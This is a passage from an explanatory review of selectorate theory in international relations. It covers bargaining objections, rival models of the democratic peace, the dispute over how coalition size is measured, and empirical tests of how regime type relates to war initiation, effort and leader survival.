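If a larger coalition multiplies a leader's costs of war, the formula implies that the risk of war falls as the challenger's coalition grows but rises as the target's does. Tripling the challenger's cost to 15 raises the threshold to 67%, because a refusal now hurts the challenger more. Doubling the target's possible costs to 10 and 30 lowers the threshold to 43%, because the challenger can gain more from a bold demand. When both coalitions grow and all three costs rise in the same proportion, the threshold stays the same. Two democracies are then no more peaceful than two autocracies, and war is most likely when an autocratic challenger faces a democratic target.

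The result for the target depends on how a larger coalition changes the target's costs. If a larger coalition added 10 to both possible costs instead of doubling them, the threshold would rise to 67%, and a democracy would be a safer target than an autocracy.

Democracies may also be more transparent than autocracies, so that a challenger has a better idea of their costs. Suppose the possible costs are 5 and 15 for an autocratic target and 20 and 40 for a democratic one. War costs the democracy more, but its high cost is only twice its low cost instead of three times. Which target is safer then depends on the challenger:

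| Challenger's cost (c1) | Threshold for autocratic target | Threshold for democratic target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 56% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 15 | 67% | 64% |

When c1 is small, transparency reverses the earlier result and puts the democracy at less risk than the autocracy. When c1 is large, the democracy's wider absolute gap, between 20 and 40, matters more, and the democracy is again at greater risk. If transparency made even the absolute gap narrower than the autocracy's, the democracy would be safer against any challenger. Transparency could therefore restore the prediction of a democratic peace, but it is an extra assumption about what outsiders know and doesn't follow from the size of W.

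The theory's originators don't seem to have answered the bargaining objection directly. In the 2025 model by Valenzuela Correa and Smith, the leader still decides alone whether to enter a dispute, and the target has no chance to offer her concessions to prevent it. Two other scholars, Hein Goemans and Mark Fey, extended the theory to include bargaining in 2009.

The objection weakens the effort rule less, because a state that would fight hard can still expect a better deal in negotiations, even if it never goes to war.

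### Other ways to explain the pairs

Krainin and Ramsay (2018), in *Dyadic Conflict*, object that selectorate theory often treats the international side as one leader's decision. In their model, two states bargain over public and private goods at the same time. An offer of x public goods and y private goods is worth x + y/m to each member of an elite of size m, but only x to an ordinary citizen. A small elite decides in an oligarchy, and the median voter in a democracy. The state making the offer doesn't know how strong the other is, so it again chooses between a safe offer and a risky one.

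Adding private goods, such as oil revenue, makes war more likely between two oligarchies and less likely between an oligarchy and a democracy, but does not change its likelihood between two democracies. When an oligarchy faces a democracy, the democracy's median voter wants only the public goods, so a peaceful deal can leave the oligarchs with the oil, which they would risk in a war. Two oligarchies both want the oil, and the more there is to seize, the harder it is to find an offer that satisfies a strong opponent without giving too much to a weak one. Krainin and Ramsay report preliminary support for the result about an oligarchy facing a democracy in data on territorial disputes.

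They also find that enlarging an oligarchy's elite without creating a democracy often makes war more likely. This would help explain the seventh regularity, on states in transition. It also suggests that increasing coalition size may make war more likely in some cases and less likely in others.

Fearon starts from what each regime can gain by conquest, which selectorate theory takes as fixed. He assumes that a democracy gives conquered people the same rights as its own citizens, so it can't exploit them. Suppose each citizen earns 1, a government can tax away at most half of that, and a war destroys a fifth of all income. Two democracies that trust each other need no armies, so their citizens keep the full 1. After a war, each citizen would have 0.8, whichever side won. A dictator who conquers a neighbour of equal size can collect 0.8 in tax from the two territories, compared with at most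 0.5 from her own alone.

A democracy next to a dictatorship has to arm, which can give it a reason to attack. If defence costs each citizen more than 0.2, a certain victory that removed the threat would leave the citizens better off than continued peace. War can break out even when both sides know everything about each other, because the dictator can't credibly promise not to arm or attack later. This gives Fearon an answer to the problem that Arena and Nicoletti raise for the 1999 game. He also finds that the democracy tends to arm more than an equally large autocracy, so greater democratic effort by itself doesn't show that selectorate theory is right.

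The drawback is that Fearon has to reintroduce norms, because his explanation now depends on whom citizens regard as their equals as well as on how they choose their leaders. If the democracy's citizens exploit conquered people and share the proceeds, victory leaves each citizen with 1.2 in the same example, and conquest is worthwhile again. Fearon calls such states colonialist democracies and finds them more prone to conflict than full democracies, which fits the record of Britain and France.

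In selectorate theory, a democracy's ability to fight hard keeps the peace by deterring other states. In Garfinkel's own model, which likewise includes future arms costs, this ability can also give the democracy a reason to start a war. Checks and balances help a democracy mobilise resources, which makes it more willing to fight because the winner of today's war can save more on arms later. Uncertainty about the next election makes it less willing, since a leader who may soon be out of office cares less about those savings. Two democracies are more peaceful than two autocracies only if the effect of electoral uncertainty is strong enough.

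## What the data show

The theory makes predictions about W, the number of backers a ruler needs, but nobody has a direct count of it. Researchers have to infer it from a country's institutions, and much of the dispute over the evidence is about how they do this.

### Measuring the two groups

The 2003 book took most of its information from the Polity project, which rates countries from −10 (fully autocratic) to +10 (fully democratic). A country gets one point for each of these conditions:

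- Its government is neither military nor partly military.
- Its chief executive did not inherit the office, receive it by appointment or win it unopposed.
- The office is open to people outside a ruling family.
- Stable political groups regularly compete for influence at the national level.

W is the total divided by four, so it can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. S depends only on the legislature. It is 0 if there is none, 0.5 if legislators inherit their seats or are chosen by the ruler, and 1 if voters elect them.

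Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors called these measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to show whether politics follows the theory on average. None of the items is a count of people. An American president and a British prime minister both get a W of 1, although the difference between their coalitions is one of the arguments for using W. A one-party state with a civilian leader and no ruling family gets 0.5, even if only a few hundred people keep that leader in power.

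The scores also can't separate the effect of a small coalition from that of a large selectorate. Clarke and Stone (2008), in "Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival," report that W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99, so they are the same variable for statistical purposes. In the theory, the loyalty norm sharply distinguishes a junta from an autocracy with rigged elections, but researchers can hardly test that distinction with these data.

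In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) tried to improve on the earlier measure of W by rebuilding it from V-Dem, a project that relies largely on country experts to rate many separate features of political systems. They compared how well the new score and eight common measures of regime type each accounted for 30 measures of government policy. The new score generally fitted the data best across all countries, and also among democracies and non-democracies separately.

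The results within each group are more interesting, because a score that only separated democracies from dictatorships would be of little use there. They partly address Gallagher and Hanson's doubt that coalition size can explain why some autocracies do so much better than others. But a score could outperform eight alternatives and still explain only a little of the difference. The results may also be circular if both the coalition score and the policy outcome come from expert opinion, since an expert who thinks well of a government may rate it generously on both.

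### The dispute over democracy

W has a correlation of about 0.8 with standard democracy scores, so a sceptic could say that it just measures democracy. The 2003 book tried to rule this out by controlling for democracy, and reported that W still had strong effects. Clarke and Stone found that the book's method did not control for democracy.

When two causes rise and fall together, an ordinary regression attributes the variation they share to neither. The book's regression included only the part of each country's democracy score that W and S could not predict, a technique called residualization. This attributed all the shared variation to W, just as leaving democracy out would have done.

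The book's result on savings shows how much this can matter. Going from the smallest coalition to the largest appeared to raise a country's savings rate by 12.64 points. The same change in W goes with a rise of 1.01 in the democracy score and 3.69 in the logarithm of GDP. In the regression, a unit of democracy lowers savings by 7.74 points and a unit of log GDP raises them by 6.24. W was therefore getting credit for

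1.01 × (−7.74) + 3.69 × 6.24 ≈ 15.2 points

that belonged to democracy and income. Without them, its effect is about −2.6 points, which is not statistically different from zero. The result on government spending changed even more awkwardly for the theory. A large coalition appeared to raise spending by 2.3% of GDP, but the corrected estimate was a statistically significant fall of 4.5%.

Clarke and Stone redid 70 of the book's estimates in this way. In 28 cases the effect was no longer significant, and in five it became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. For instance, the book attributed nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy to the largest coalitions, an estimate Clarke and Stone consider more than four times too high. A few results became stronger, including those on trade and the number of doctors,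 but the findings on economic growth and civil liberties, which mattered more to the theory, did not hold up.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), the theory's originators, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, accepted the criticism of residualization and ran new tests without it, controlling instead for the elements of democracy other than W. W had the predicted effect, with statistical significance, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. It also explained more of the variation than those other elements did for 25 of the 31.

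These numbers conflict with Clarke and Stone's less than they seem to, because the two teams controlled for different things. An overall democracy score contains much of the information that goes into W. If a large coalition is a big part of what makes a country democratic, holding the whole score constant removes much of the effect the theory is about. Clarke and Stone reply that the book should then have openly left democracy out, instead of claiming that W had an effect independent of it.

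The retest is good evidence that the way a country chooses its leader matters more for these goods than its other democratic institutions do, but weaker evidence that the number of backers is the reason. Three of the four items in W describe how open and competitive politics is, and competition could improve policy in some other way.

Clarke and Stone also tried another measure of W/S, from G. Bingham Powell's research on elections in established democracies. Ten results significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were insignificant and only two supported it. These results fit poorly with the later claim that the V-Dem indicator works well among democracies, and suggest that findings about W depend considerably on who measured it and how.

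### Choosing wars and fighting them

In 2004 the theory's originators tested five new predictions about war on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. This was a harder test than explaining the eight regularities, which they had in mind when they built the model.

Two pieces of military advice, each suited to the kind of leader its author served, illustrate the theory's predictions. Sun Tzu, writing for a monarch about 2,500 years ago, recommended short wars that don't drain the treasury. Caspar Weinberger, the American secretary of defense, argued in 1984 that the United States should fight only for vital interests and then commit enough force to win.

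The results matched all five predictions. Leaders with large coalitions were reluctant to go to war unless their odds of winning were overwhelming. They were also selective about lesser disputes, though less so than about wars, as expected if a leader can still back out of a dispute before it becomes a defeat. Leaders with small coalitions were no more willing to enter a dispute or a war when their odds were good than when they were bad. The results also held when each country was compared only with itself.

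In wars that didn't end quickly, where the theory expects a difference, democratic leaders tried harder than autocrats to win. They also demobilized much more slowly afterwards. According to the theory, they keep spending to protect what they won, while autocrats return the money to their backers. The slower demobilization may also partly result from the kinds of peace democracies impose, because a victor who wants to change another country's policies may have to keep troops there.

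The finding about autocrats is stronger than the theory requires. Even a secure dictator should at least slightly prefer a war she will win, so a complete lack of selectivity is a little suspicious. It could mean that the measured odds of winning poorly reflect what autocrats believed at the time.

### Is defeat really worse for democrats?

Much of the theory of war depends on how leaders keep or lose office. Ryan Kennedy re-examined the evidence on this in a 2009 critique. According to the course notes *Selectorate theory*, the critique focuses on whether W or W/S predicts leaders' survival. This is hard to test because incumbents never lose office in the basic model and the older scores can't separate the effect of W from that of W/S.

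*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), by Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans, challenges selectorate theory more directly. It finds that the outcome of a war affects a democratic leader's hold on office less than a dictator's. One likely reason is that democratic leaders often lose office over prices, scandals and term limits, so a defeat changes their prospects less.

Selectorate theory requires the opposite, because it explains democrats' caution by the greater danger they face from defeat. If the two leaders in the previous section's example swapped their chances of survival, they would swap thresholds too, with the autocrat wanting a 70% chance of victory and the democrat only 30%. The effort rule would be affected less, since it depends mainly on how many people share the money a leader saves by not fighting.

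Debs and Goemans still expect democracies to keep the peace with one another, but they argue that this is because democratic leaders risk less by making concessions. A democrat who loses office usually goes home, while a fallen dictator may face exile, prison or death. Suppose that office is worth 10 to each leader, that the dictator would also go to prison on losing it, a further loss of 40, and that a concession adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing office. The expected loss from the concession is then 1 for the democrat and 5 for the dictator. In selectorate theory, by contrast, two democracies avoid war because each leader is afraid of losing it.

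Defenders of selectorate theory can argue that if democratic leaders avoid the wars that would ruin them, their defeats will tend to be smaller, and the data will understate what a serious defeat would do. The 1995 study by Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson also supports the theory on this point, at least for leaders with long experience in office. But defenders can't simply assume that democratic leaders are selective about wars, because that is one of the things the theory is supposed to explain.

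### Do democracies try harder, or have more friends?

The evidence on effort is also divided. *Butter Versus Guns?* (Biles 2013), a student conference paper, reviews a 2007 study by Benjamin Goldsmith that compared countries' defence efforts between 1886 and 1997. Goldsmith found that democracies do try harder in war, but he found little evidence that coalition size explains this. He found more support for political competition and checks on the executive as explanations.

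Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, by contrast, found no significant relationship between regime type and effort, whether they measured effort by military spending or by the share of the population in uniform. Goldsmith suggested that his estimates of national income were better than theirs. Biles points out that this could explain the disagreement about spending but not the one about soldiers. Biles also argues that voters' dislike of casualties and long wars gives elected leaders a reason to fight with fewer resources than the military wants. The theory treats victory as a benefit to everyone, but a conscript's family may well put a low value on winning a distant war.

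Researchers dispute whether democracies win more of their wars, a pattern that selectorate theory attributes to greater effort. When Alexander Downes reclassified some of the states in Reiter and Stam's data as having joined a war already under way, and counted draws as well as wins and losses, the link between regime type and winning was no longer statistically significant.

Even if democracies do win more often, their allies may be the reason. Benjamin Graham, Erik Gartzke and Christopher Fariss argue in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) that democracies fight alongside more partners, and more powerful ones, who bring troops and equipment and may add legitimacy and confidence. They also suggest that democracies fight for goals whose benefits are easier to share. For example, removing a threat makes every partner safer, while a captured oilfield has to be divided among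 them.

That last point is close to selectorate theory, which predicts that leaders with large coalitions will fight for public goods. Both accounts could be partly right if coalition size shapes what a democracy fights for and those aims then attract allies. But a large alliance can win without every member trying hard, so democracies' winning record is poor evidence that leaders with large coalitions put more effort into war.

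### Disputes over a leader's time in office

In a recent test, Valenzuela Correa and Smith looked at the same leaders at different points in their careers. They used 156,514 leader-months from 178 states between 1840 and 2014, and recorded whether each state started or was the target of a militarized interstate dispute that month.

New democrats and new autocrats started disputes at similar rates, and then they diverged. These are the changes in the odds after ten years in office that their main estimates imply:

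| | Autocrats | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Starting any dispute | 43% higher | 26% lower |
| Starting a dispute that turned violent | 68% higher | 43% lower |

Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model predicts the rise but not the decline. They suggest that the decline occurs because democrats deal early on with the issues they care about most. The decline may also reflect differences between countries and periods. When they compared each country with itself and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year, the rise among autocrats remained, but the estimates imply almost no change for democrats over the first ten years.

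In the main estimates, the rate at which autocrats start disputes peaks after about eleven years in office and returns to its initial level after about 24. The model predicts that the rate should level off, rather than fall, as backers become certain of their places. The estimates fit better with Daehee Bak's argument that conflict is most likely in the middle of an autocrat's rule, after the early power struggles and before the final decline. Few leaders last 24 years, though, so the estimates for the longest tenures are uncertain.

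The data give little support to the prediction that established autocrats attract more challenges. The main estimates imply that their odds of being a target are only about 1% higher after ten years, and that their odds of being a target in a violent dispute are about 5% lower. Valenzuela Correa and Smith reply that leaders have less control over whether others challenge them. This is true, but the prediction was that other states would respond to an autocrat's declining effort, and there is little sign that they do.

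The test also doesn't follow the theory closely. It classes a country as a democracy if its Polity score is above 7, so it doesn't measure W, and it doesn't test the prediction about effort. It doesn't account for who the opponent was, so it can't show whether democracies treat one another differently. Autocrats who lasted ten years may also have been more secure or more aggressive from the start than those who fell early.

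Even the similarity between new leaders disappears when the analysis controls for income, population and growth, which restricts the data to recent decades. A new leader of a weak democracy then has about half the odds of starting a dispute that a comparable autocrat has.

### Competition and checks on the executive

Other researchers accept that domestic institutions keep democracies at peace but credit different ones. Kenneth Schultz emphasises transparency, because a government that must argue its case in public finds it hard to bluff. He found support for this effect but not for a separate effect of accountability and competition. Reiter and Erik Tillman found that stable democracies in which more of the public helps choose the leader start fewer disputes, a finding closer to selectorate theory.

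In *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict*, Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues (2017) argue that a large coalition does little to restrain a leader unless an organised opposition can point out her mistakes. Without an opposition, her backers may not know that they are getting poor public goods, or may be unable to do anything about it. An opposition can attack a war against a democracy as illegitimate, unnecessary and hard to win, but those criticisms have less force if the enemy is a dictator.

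Researchers tested competing explanations for the democratic peace using about a million observations from 1951 to 2006, each covering one state's opportunity to start a crisis with another in a given year. They split the Polity dataset's information into separate scores for political competition, participation and constraints on the executive to compare them as explanations. They conclude that competition is a compelling explanation for why democracies avoid war with one another.

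This result is less damaging to selectorate theory than it sounds. Goldsmith and colleagues connect the theory with participation, but their participation score barely distinguishes autocracies from democracies. Autocracies average 14.1 out of 20 and democracies 16.6, while on competition autocracies average 5.1 and democracies 18.2. A dictatorship that lets everyone cast a meaningless vote can score well on participation, so participation is a better proxy for the size of the selectorate (S) than for the size of the winning coalition (W). Their competition score is the average of two Polity items that the 2003 book used to build its measure of W.

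The overlap also affects their main historical example, Peru. Peru never started a conflict with a democratic Ecuador while Peru's political competition was high, but did so three times after 1941 when competition was lower. Peru's executive faced strong constraints in two of those conflicts, in 1981 and 1991, so constraints alone were evidently not enough to prevent conflict. The example can't show whether competition or coalition size made the difference, because a change that makes elections more competitive can raise both scores.
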